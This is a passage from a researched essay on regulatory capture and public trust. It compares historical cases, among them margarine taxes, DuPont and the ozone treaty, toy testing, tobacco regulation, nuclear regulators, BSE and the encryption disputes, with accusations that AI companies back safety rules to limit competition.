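The taxes drove many sellers out of the trade. *Oleomargarine* (1888), an article in New Zealand's Otago Witness, reports that the number of American firms dealing in margarine fell from 7,302 to 1,584 in 1887. State taxes later had a similar effect. Dewees found that after a wave of these taxes around 1930, the number of licensed shops fell by 91% in states that taxed even white margarine at 10 cents a pound, and by 99.8% in those that charged 15 cents. The backers of these newer laws said openly that they meant to protect dairies.

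Sellers did pass margarine off as butter. The Senate Finance Committee's *Issues of Oleomargarine Tax Repeal* (1948) summarises testimony from the American Butter Institute, which counted 29,846 convictions for this between 1911 and 1926. The institute had an interest in a high figure, but the Treasury, which wanted to abolish the margarine taxes, agreed that they had begun as a response to widespread fraud. The taxes probably also made the fraud worse, because sellers who passed margarine off as butter could avoid paying them. As early as 1887 the commissioner who collected the taxes asked Congress to reduce fraudulent sales by cutting dealers' fees to a quarter of their level.

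The health claim was much weaker. Anton Carlson, a physiologist at the University of Chicago, told senators in 1948 that butter and margarine were equally nutritious. He and two colleagues had found that children whose only table fat was margarine grew normally. A professor of dairy industry in Wisconsin objected that Carlson's records covered only six months to two years. Carlson was also describing margarine with added vitamins. Early margarine had none, so it may well have been less nutritious than butter, but vitamins were unknown in 1886 and could not have been a reason for the tax. Distillations' *Butter-in-Law* (2014) describes how scientists linked trans fats to heart disease in the 1990s, which was also too late to have motivated the tax.

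The pollster Lawrence Benson reported to the Senate on a 1948 opinion survey of 608 people, 82% of whom did not know how high the tax on yellow margarine was. Stigler thought that policies of this kind depend on this kind of ignorance to survive. Still, 68% wanted to repeal the tax, while 55% expected that some restaurants would serve yellow margarine and claim it was butter. At least 23% must have wanted to repeal the tax even though they expected this deception.

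Congress repealed the federal taxes in 1950, but distrust was probably not the main cause. By then manufacturers were making margarine from soybeans and other American crops, so Midwestern politicians had farmers on both sides of the question, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine*. The bill that the Senate Finance Committee recommended in 1949 replaced the taxes with labelling rules. Restaurants had to announce that they served yellow margarine, and each portion had to be labelled or triangular. These rules dealt with Reeder's 1877 complaint without a tax. Some states kept their restrictions longer. Wisconsin lifted its own only in 1967, when smugglers were bringing in yellow margarine wholesale from neighbouring states (American Heritage's *Time Machine*).

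### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and to make foam. In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The American company DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs, according to a 1986 newsletter by Peter Montague.

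DuPont resisted regulation for years, partly through an industry group called the Alliance, but in 1986 it came out in favour of worldwide limits. A spokesman credited new research, including the discovery that ozone over the South Pole dropped by 40% each winter. The company was more guarded in its position statement, where it said that the main scientific uncertainties might take decades to resolve but that limiting emissions would be "prudent" in the meantime. It also asked for a United Nations agreement, citing "significant trade and economic" questions. Limits in the United States alone would have burdened DuPont but not its foreign competitors, and in 1987 the company was still telling Congress that no immediate crisis justified them.

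That September, representatives of 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, the protocol froze CFC production at 1986 levels and then required a 20% cut in consumption by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Historians disagree about what changed the company's mind. In *There's money in the air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) point to its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont and a few other producers already had promising alternatives. Customers had little reason to switch on their own, at least in food packaging, where an industry spokesman expected the substitutes to cost slightly more. A treaty would force them to switch and create a market for the new chemicals.

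DuPont's representative, in Glas, *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, presented the phase-out of CFCs as a response to recent advances in scientific research. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) rules out a change of leadership as the cause, because the management stayed consistent while the strategy changed. The environmental group Greenpeace makes a claim in its case study *Du Pont* that fits poorly with the company's explanation. It claims that DuPont suspended its research into alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected the government to act.

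If Greenpeace is right, the existence of substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, because DuPont could expect to make money from them only if governments restricted CFCs. Governments were more likely to do that after scientists found the hole in the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe allow for this, because they count the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation among the causes. The science could therefore have influenced DuPont by raising moral concerns within the company or by making it expect regulation, and its public conduct would have looked much the same either way.

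The case also shows how easily outsiders can misjudge a costly signal. Anyone who knew about DuPont's alternatives would have thought its offer to give up an established product a much smaller sacrifice than it seemed, and perhaps not a sacrifice at all.

There is no serious doubt that ozone depletion is dangerous. The Montreal Protocol has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) notes that scientists have since documented the ozone layer's recovery. Greenpeace still distrusted DuPont after the treaty was signed, but the treaty remained well regarded. Dialogue Earth disputes the popular story that settled science led to the treaty and the treaty led to the substitutes, but it still calls the treaty arguably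 the most successful international environmental agreement in history. One likely reason for this reputation is that independent scientists were measuring the ozone, so governments did not have to rely on DuPont's word.

### Toy testing after the 2007 recalls

In 2007 the toy maker Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price issued six recalls covering more than 2 million toys, and later paid a $2.3 million penalty for violating the ban on lead paint. Several dozen other companies also recalled toys that year. According to Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009), frightened parents pressured Congress, which passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA) in 2008.

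The law set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It also required companies of every size to have an outside laboratory test their products for children 12 and under, as the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* explains. The National Association of Manufacturers protested that thousands of businesses could not meet the lead limits. Mattel lobbied for an exception that would let a company use its own laboratory if a "firewall" protected the testers from pressure by their employer. Reason's *Plastic Politics* reports that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for this exception. That figure is probably too high, because *CPSC Exempts Mattel From Toy Testing Requirement*, citing the Associated Press, gives $1 million as Mattel's total federal lobbying spending in 2007.

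Outside tests cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars per product, a fixed cost that burdens small companies most. A $1,000 test adds $10 to the price of each toy in a batch of 100 wooden trains, but only one cent to each of 100,000 plastic ones. Mattel already had laboratories in several countries. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that enforces the law, approved seven of them, the first to qualify for the exception. It approved two more of Mattel's in April 2010. According to a CPSC notice, 11 company laboratories had been approved by then, so Mattel owned nine of the 11.

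Mattel had an advantage over small toy makers in testing costs. It is less clear whether Mattel was better off than it would have been without the law, because that depends on how many small makers closed and where their customers went.

The danger was real, since lead poisons children and Mattel's own recalls had proved that it was getting into toys. The CPSC also had a safety argument for the exception. Its spokesman said Mattel had proved that its laboratories were free of undue corporate influence. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that the commissioners unanimously approved the second group of laboratories after Mattel showed that in-house testing would protect children at least as well as outside testing. Mattel had no further lead recalls between 2007 and the first approvals. The exception may therefore have been safe but still unfair to competitors.

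Small companies were furious. Learning Resources' *CPSIA* (2010), a post on a rival toy company's blog, sarcastically told readers to wipe away their tears for "little Mattel", whose last quarterly revenue was $880 million. The post objected that it was unfair for Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, to avoid one of its most expensive requirements. It did not dispute that lead is dangerous. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the CPSC had granted the first exception "quietly", which is unlikely to have made the agency look more neutral.

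Congress gave small manufacturers some relief in August 2011 with an amendment, Public Law 112-28. A company with annual revenue of $1 million or less can register with the CPSC and skip outside testing for many requirements on any product if it makes no more than 7,500 units of it a year. Its toys must still meet the same limits, and it still needs outside tests for the hazards Congress considered most serious, including lead paint. Adler (2011), in *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, defended the testing rules the commission approved that October, arguing that manufacturers should check their products before selling them. In the CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, businesses credited the agency's later measures with reducing the burden on small companies, though some still wanted more exemptions.

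### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

When Congress considered letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes, it was already well established that smoking kills. Surprisingly, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and then the country's largest cigarette company, supported the idea. In an open letter to legislators, it acknowledged that critics were "skeptical of our motives". The company publicly gave a business reason for wanting regulation, which was that it would bring stability and predictability.

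Philip Morris's private papers, later made public through lawsuits, contain another reason for its support of tobacco regulation. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) describes research by Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who found that the company changed its position as part of a broad effort to redefine itself as socially responsible. In market research commissioned by Philip Morris, 63% of the public thought that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. The company therefore had reason to expect that regulation would make cigarettes look less harmful.

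Philip Morris lobbied for the bill alongside health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an alliance like that of Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, while its rival Reynolds lobbied against it. The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*, a hostile commentary, calculates that Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million the industry had spent on lobbying since 2003. Those totals include lobbying on subjects other than the bill.

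Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. It gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco products, restricted how companies could market them, and required the agency to review any product not already on sale in February 2007.

Rivals said that these restrictions would freeze market shares with Philip Morris in front. This is plausible, because a company that cannot advertise freely will struggle to win customers from a well-known brand, and one that needs permission for a new product cannot easily compete by inventing one. Robert Levy, chairman of the free-market Cato Institute, told Investor's Business Daily in May 2009 that the law would "lock in" the company's share. Opponents made these forecasts before the law took effect, so they do not measure what it did.

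Landman, writing for the website PR Watch, quotes an objection from Joel Nitzkin, who led the tobacco work of a public health physicians' association. Nitzkin said the bill protected the cigarettes already on sale and made it harder to introduce products that might be less harmful. If he was right, the provision that helped Philip Morris against its competitors was also bad for smokers' health.

Philip Morris's support for the bill divided people who agreed about smoking. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) mentions a tobacco expert who suggested renaming the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act", and a lobbyist for the American Lung Association who was cynical at first but came to believe that the company had changed its aims. The article argues that the company's support helped Philip Morris and harmed the FDA. Vince Willmore, the spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, conceded that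 the bill could strengthen Philip Morris but supported it because he thought the FDA needed the power. His support did not depend on trusting the company or knowing its motives.

### Rules that serve the public and a producer

The ozone treaty is the clearest case of a rule that both protected the public and helped an established producer. DuPont may have profited from it, but the world would have been far worse off without it, so even someone who thinks DuPont captured the treaty should call the capture weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The margarine taxes look more like strong capture. The fraud was real, but labels could have prevented much of it, and the taxes made a cheap food more expensive for people who could not afford butter. The toy and tobacco laws are harder to judge because the case for each depends on how much harm it prevented and how many competitors it weakened, and critics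 at the time could only guess at both.

The motives behind the margarine laws were also more open. Miller admitted that he was using a tax for something other than revenue, and the sponsors of the later state laws openly said whom they wanted to protect. Philip Morris had an undisclosed reason for supporting its law, but the danger that law addressed was beyond dispute. In these cases, how well backers hid their interests was a poor guide to whether the public needed the rule.

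In three of the cases, critics could ask to change only the provision that favoured the established producer. Congress could drop the margarine tax and keep the labels, and it could excuse small toy makers from some tests and keep the limits on lead. Nitzkin likewise objected to the tobacco law's treatment of new products. This kind of change was not possible with the ozone treaty, because ending CFCs itself created the market for DuPont's substitutes. Someone who suspects an AI safety bill could look for a similar provision, such as a clause that lets large developers test their own models while small ones have to pay for outside testers.

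These four cases don't show how often safety rules protect established producers. Writers remember them because somebody gained, and a search for more cases like them would miss the rules that large companies supported and then lost money on, as well as the many bills that never became law. To estimate how common the pattern is, a researcher would have to list every safety rule from some period, regardless of who backed it, and compare market shares before and after. The evidence about trust is even more limited. Apart from Benson's 608 interviews, it consists mostly of remarks by competitors and campaigners, who had their own reasons for speaking up.

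## Historical cases: regulators that lost trust and attempts to restore it

Scandals at public agencies tend to leave better evidence about trust than quarrels between competitors, because governments respond with inquiries, new institutions and sometimes surveys. In the United States, Britain and Japan, critics accused safety agencies of playing down a danger to protect an industry. American officials who tried to control encryption in the 1990s faced the opposite accusation, that they were citing a danger to gain access to everyone's private messages.

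### The Atomic Energy Commission

Walker's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (2000) describes how a 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three conflicting jobs. The agency had to develop nuclear weapons, encourage companies to build nuclear power plants, and protect the public from the hazards of those plants.

By the late 1960s, power companies were building reactors so large that a melting core might break through the containment building around it. Safety therefore came to depend on emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to flood the core with water if a pipe burst. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho simulated a burst pipe using an electrically heated core 9 inches long (a real one measured 144). Steam pressure kept the water out of the core, and about 90% of it escaped through the break.

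The AEC tried to keep these results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to the official history published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC wanted to avoid a public debate that could slow orders for new plants. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was also asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor, and the AEC had already diverted money from safety research to that project.

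This is good evidence that promoting the industry influenced what the AEC told people, but not that its staff thought the plants were dangerous. The model differed in important ways from a power reactor, and the regulatory staff expected to settle the technical questions soon. The AEC also set temporary limits on heat that would force some plants to run at lower power. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant in 1979, the emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of water to a trickle.

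The AEC's two roles also conflicted over the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers, which could harm fish. The AEC said it had legal authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But it opposed bills to extend its authority to warm water unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would be at a competitive disadvantage. In a separate dispute, a federal appeals court ruled in July 1971 that the AEC had to make its own assessments of new plants' environmental effects, writing that its "crabbed interpretation" of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

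By then, concessions did little to help. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory funded by the AEC, had claimed that if all Americans received the permitted dose of radiation, 17,000 more of them would get cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought the risk was far smaller, and in 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of the radioactivity the rules allowed. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold. Many critics were unimpressed because they doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits.

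Openness did not help at first either. In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held 135 days of public hearings on emergency cooling, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings led to small but important improvements in the rules, but they also revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed. According to the NRC's history, the hearings further damaged the agency's credibility. Seaborg's successor, James Schlesinger, had meanwhile accepted the court's ruling and told the industry that the AEC would now act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest". Many environmentalists welcomed this, but the disputes continued.

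Some of the distrust the AEC met came from the Vietnam War, which had made many Americans suspicious of official statements in general. After a debate between a radiation expert from a government laboratory and a critic of the AEC, one college student said of the expert, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would regulate nuclear power, and a separate agency for energy research. The law was signed on 11 October, and the two agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Critics had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and the split was partly meant to restore trust. But Nixon had also asked for a new agency during the energy crisis, presumably to get plants licensed faster.

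The split did not produce a quick recovery in public support. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that supporters of nuclear power had once outnumbered opponents three to one in the Harris poll, but only two to one by October 1978. After the accident the following March, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. One of the NRC's own commissioners told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Inspectors relied heavily on the industry's records and often made no independent checks. Congress had changed the agency's legal duties, but the NRC had taken over many of the AEC's habits along with its regulatory work. In 1987, The Scientist's *The NRC Puts Safety Second* reported that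 the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had campaigned against the AEC, was still making the same complaint.

In a later survey, *Who Does the Public Trust on Nuclear Energy?* (Bisconti, 2023), Americans rated the NRC among the five most credible of ten sources of information. A safety engineer at a local nuclear plant also ranked in the top five despite having an obvious interest in defending the plant, so people do not automatically dismiss experts who have a stake in the matter. But the survey cannot show that splitting up the AEC earned the NRC this reputation, because nobody had asked the same question about the AEC.

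The separation may also weaken. A presidential order of May 2025 requires a major revision of the NRC's rules by the end of 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance). The NRC's chairman, Nieh (2026), told the Senate that the agency's actions now will determine whether nuclear power is "deployable at scale", though he insisted that its safety decisions remain independent of the Department of Energy. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster licensing but warns that the NRC must not lose the public's confidence as a result of the changes. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* replies that the NRC must be independent of the industry but has never been fully independent of the rest of the government. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, equalling the record, but people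 who want more electricity may favour nuclear power without having any opinion of the NRC.

### Mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British herds in the 1980s because cattle ate feed that contained the remains of other animals. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and much of the government's work on food safety. Ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, causing a fatal brain disease called variant CJD.

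The public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, judged the government less harshly than the many people who remember a cover-up. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) states that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". The inquiry found that ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. It also found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers at the expense of consumers, and that most of those responsible for the response before March 1996 "emerge with credit".

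The BSE Inquiry still called the government's campaign of reassurance a mistake. As evidence accumulated that BSE might behave differently from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, the government did not hide the findings, but it did not tell people that human infection now seemed more likely. Some official statements did not mention that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses and others followed the precautions. People therefore believed that BSE could not infect humans, and the inquiry considered this an important reason they felt betrayed in 1996.

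Reassuring the public about BSE may have reduced safety as well as trust. The government had introduced precautions in case the disease could kill people, but did not explain this possibility to those who had to carry them out. The inquiry found that the widespread belief that BSE was harmless to humans affected how rigorously they applied the precautions.

Newspapers and politicians gave the findings a sharper tone. The Irish Times ran the headline *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, although the article also reported the finding that the government had not lied. The Telegraph quoted the inquiry's description of an approach "whose object was sedation", along with Phillips's remark that anyone hoping for villains or scapegoats would be disappointed. In the parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, whose party had been in opposition during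 the crisis, spoke of "institutional failings and political failings".

If Phillips was right, officials believed their reassurances, so the reassurances were not a pretext. The loss of trust was still severe. Smith, Young and Gibson (1999), in *How now, mad‐cow?*, happened to be surveying meat consumers in central Scotland just before the announcement. They questioned 50 of the same people again within three days of it and concluded that trust in sources of information had fallen. The sample was tiny, but few studies of a scandal include data from before it.

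A larger survey in Northern Ireland in 1998, published by the research archive ARK, asked people whose statements about BSE they would have most confidence in. Only 7% chose a government scientist, compared with 18% for a scientist in the meat industry and 43% for one at a university. Asked whom they would trust least, 30% named the government scientist and 15% named the meat industry scientist. Respondents trusted a scientist with an open commercial interest more than one who was supposed to protect them.

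People lost less trust in their food than in the government. In a poll for the Cabinet Office, reported in Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999), most respondents did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, but 86% had confidence in the food they ate.

In April 2000 the government moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency (FSA), which did not answer to the agriculture ministry. Its first chairman, Krebs (2005), said that its board had discussed and decided food policy in public from the beginning. Between 50 and 100 people usually attended the meetings, and 1,800 more watched his last one online. The FSA also promised to admit uncertainty, for instance about whether BSE had infected sheep, which addressed the fault Phillips had found in the old statements.

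Early figures on public trust in the FSA were encouraging. The National Audit Office (2003) reported that 60% of the public were confident in the FSA's role in 2002. Concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002 (FeedNavigator, *Is food safety less of a worry now?*, 2003). A minister told Parliament that about 80% of people who had heard of the FSA trusted it (Hansard, 2002). Only 71% had heard of it, so roughly 57% of all consumers both knew of the FSA and trusted it.

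The minister also admitted that the old ministry had never run similar surveys, so nobody can say how much more the public trusted the FSA than its predecessor, or how much of the damage from 1996 had already faded by the time the agency opened. Concern about BSE might also have fallen without a new agency, because the disease was becoming rarer in cattle.

Even the FSA's own figures are hard to compare. Atkinson (2010), in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, found that 63% of respondents were confident in the FSA's role but only 50% rated it as an organisation they could trust. The 50% is not directly comparable with the 80% of 2002 because it came from a different survey. Atkinson thought even the recent changes in the trust figure were probably due to the wording, order and answer scale of the questions. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, made a similar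 point about the gap between trust and confidence. The trust question used a seven-point scale from no trust at all to complete trust, whereas the confidence question used five verbal answers such as "fairly confident". The best evidence of a lasting improvement is that confidence in all the organisations that protect food safety rose fairly steadily in a single series of surveys from 2001 to 2010, when it stood at 59%.

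Trust remains a problem for the Food Standards Agency (FSA). In its *Food and You 2* (2026), which surveyed 5,898 adults in the summer of 2025, 79% of those who knew something about the FSA trusted it to do its job. A few months later, the agency's monthly online survey, the *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026), put the figure at 60% to 62%. Trust in the FSA had also dipped between late 2022 and mid-2023, when the agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* reported that trust in the British government was at a record low. Even an independent agency may lose trust when people lose faith in the state as a whole.

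The FSA was independent of farmers, but it was also accused of bias. An official review in 2005 recorded concerns that it favoured genetically modified food and was hostile to organic farming. The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* claimed that these positions had caused a "widespread loss of confidence", but its sister paper had long campaigned on both issues. The Grocer quoted the reviewer, Baroness Dean, as saying that most stakeholders thought the FSA's achievements far outweighed the criticism.

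### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. It reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA had also learned of precautions that the American NRC ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but had not passed them on. The commission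 thought these precautions might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

These findings are much harsher than those of the Phillips Inquiry. British officials had underestimated a danger that scientists did not yet understand, whereas the Japanese regulators had left a known weakness uncorrected. The Diet commission called this "regulatory capture" and attributed it partly to NISA's lack of expertise. It also described how TEPCO resisted new safety rules through the power companies' trade association, because the rules could interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. This evidence comes close to the proof of intent and influence that Carpenter and Moss demand.

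NISA had also compromised public consultation. In July 2011 another power company, Chubu Electric, disclosed that NISA had asked it to arrange for local people to ask favourable questions at a public meeting in 2007. Such disclosures give citizens reason to doubt even meetings where officials appear to listen.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The new authority broadcasts its main meetings, and the law limits how freely its staff can return to ministries that promote nuclear power. It issued stricter standards in July 2013, and no reactor restarted under them until August 2015. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The refusal is good evidence that the authority will act against a power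 company's interests.

It is much less clear whether the public noticed. In February 2023, a poll by the Asahi Shimbun newspaper found that 51% of respondents supported restarting reactors and 42% opposed it, the first majority in favour in its polls since the accident. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had recently driven up energy prices, and someone worried about electricity bills could support restarts while distrusting the authority.

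### The encryption disputes

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls so that eavesdroppers could not understand them. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, divided between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authorisation could listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the encryption method and kept it secret. The NSA had a conflict of interest, because it protected American communications but also intercepted foreign ones, and good encryption made interception harder.

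Criminals could use encryption, and officials said openly that they wanted to be able to wiretap those who did. The government described the Clipper chip as voluntary. But in 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained documents in which the FBI and other agencies had advised the White House, two months before the chip was announced, that such a system would work only if the law required everyone to use government-approved encryption. The stated aim was sincere, but opponents had been right to suspect that officials were considering making approved encryption compulsory without saying so.

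A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994 found that 80% opposed the chip after the interviewer told them about it. Two-thirds considered the privacy of phone calls more important than the ability of the police to tap them. These results do not prove that they thought the policy was a pretext, because someone could believe the government's whole case and still decide that the loss of privacy was too great.

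The government tried to reassure cryptographers by inviting five outside experts to examine the secret method. In 1993 they reported no significant risk of anyone breaking it, but other cryptographers could not repeat the check. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a flaw in another part of the system let users keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from listening in. This defeated the purpose of the chip, which few people bought.

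Export controls, which governments now also apply to AI technology, caused a longer dispute. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and for most of the 1990s companies could freely export only products with weak keys, typically 40 bits long. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key can take 65,536 times as many tries as a 40-bit one. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have found a 40-bit key in a few seconds. This showed publicly that the rules left foreign customers with poor protection, whatever the government's motives.

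Officials had often suggested that critics would change their minds if they knew the secret evidence. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, tested this in a study published in 1996. Thirteen of the study committee's 16 members received security clearances and classified briefings. The committee concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the public could debate the policy adequately without the classified information.

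Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour. The judges objected that the licensing rules restricted scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards, so they did not have to decide whether national security was a pretext. The ruling set no lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

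In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Researchers could publish source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case and the work of cryptographers had added to the pressure for these changes, but so had American software companies, which feared losing sales to foreign competitors.

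Encryption was slow to cause the feared harm to ordinary police work. In 2000, the first year American courts counted such cases, investigators encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from understanding the conversations. The count doesn't cover foreign intelligence, where the NSA's losses may have been greater and would have remained secret.

The new rules ended the dispute over exports but did not settle whether cryptographers could trust the NSA. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had secretly worked to weaken encryption products and standards. The government's standards agency then advised against using a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted and some cryptographers had suspected since 2007.

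### Separation, openness and a change of policy

Separating promotion from regulation gave the agencies more freedom to act against an industry, but it is hard to show that it restored confidence. The NRC kept some of the AEC's habits for years. The British and Japanese reforms combined separation with more open meetings, and in both countries the original danger became less prominent over time. Surveys that began after the reforms could not be used to separate the effects of these changes, even if their questions had been consistent.

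Openness affected the AEC and the FSA differently. A likely reason is that the AEC held its hearings only after critics had learned of results it was withholding, so each disagreement among its experts looked like something else it had hidden. The FSA had no such history and warned people about uncertainty before they could discover it themselves. Two cases are too few to confirm this explanation.

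A change of policy did not work for the AEC, but it settled most of the argument over encryption exports. After the AEC cut permitted radiation a hundredfold, people still had to rely on the AEC. The export rules of 2000 left companies free to sell strong encryption, so their customers no longer had to rely on the government's good intentions. A government can therefore end a dispute by giving up a power, without becoming more trusted, but only if the public can do without the protection that the power was meant to provide, which people living near a nuclear plant could not.

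What an agency can do to dispel suspicion also depends on what people suspect it of. Japan's new authority could show its independence by keeping a reactor closed, because people had suspected its predecessor of being too lenient. If the NSA had refused more export licences, the refusals would only have confirmed what cryptographers already believed. An AI safety regulator could face both kinds of critic at once, so blocking a model would reassure some and alarm others.

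## AI companies accused of using safety to limit competition

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. He proposed an agency that would license AI projects above a certain capability level and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and was ahead of its competitors. Stigler expected established industries to ask for control over who may enter their market, which is what licensing provides.

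The best-known accusations came that October. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now runs a fund that builds AI startups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Both accusers had interests of their own, since Ng's startups benefit from cheap models and Meta was competing with OpenAI by giving its models away.

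Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. But he did not propose a bill, so nobody could check which developers the rules would cover or what a licence would require.

In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. In May 2025 Altman, who had earlier called for licences, told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model. This change is odd if he had wanted licences to hold back competitors, since competition was growing, and just as odd if he had wanted them for safety, since the models were becoming more capable. Perhaps OpenAI found regulation less attractive once officials were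 writing it.

### California's two bills

Both sides argued over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and more than $100 million of computing. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. A startup that could not raise $100 million for a single training run would have had no duties under the bill unless it spent more than $10 million modifying another developer's covered model.

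OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training similar models, supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. The opposition from most of the leading companies suggests that the bill would not mainly have protected them.

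Critics had a better argument about open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that developers would stop publishing models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and making anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for the result. Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 40% of the threshold. A successor trained with three times as many would have crossed it, and Meta would have had to take reasonable care over a model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

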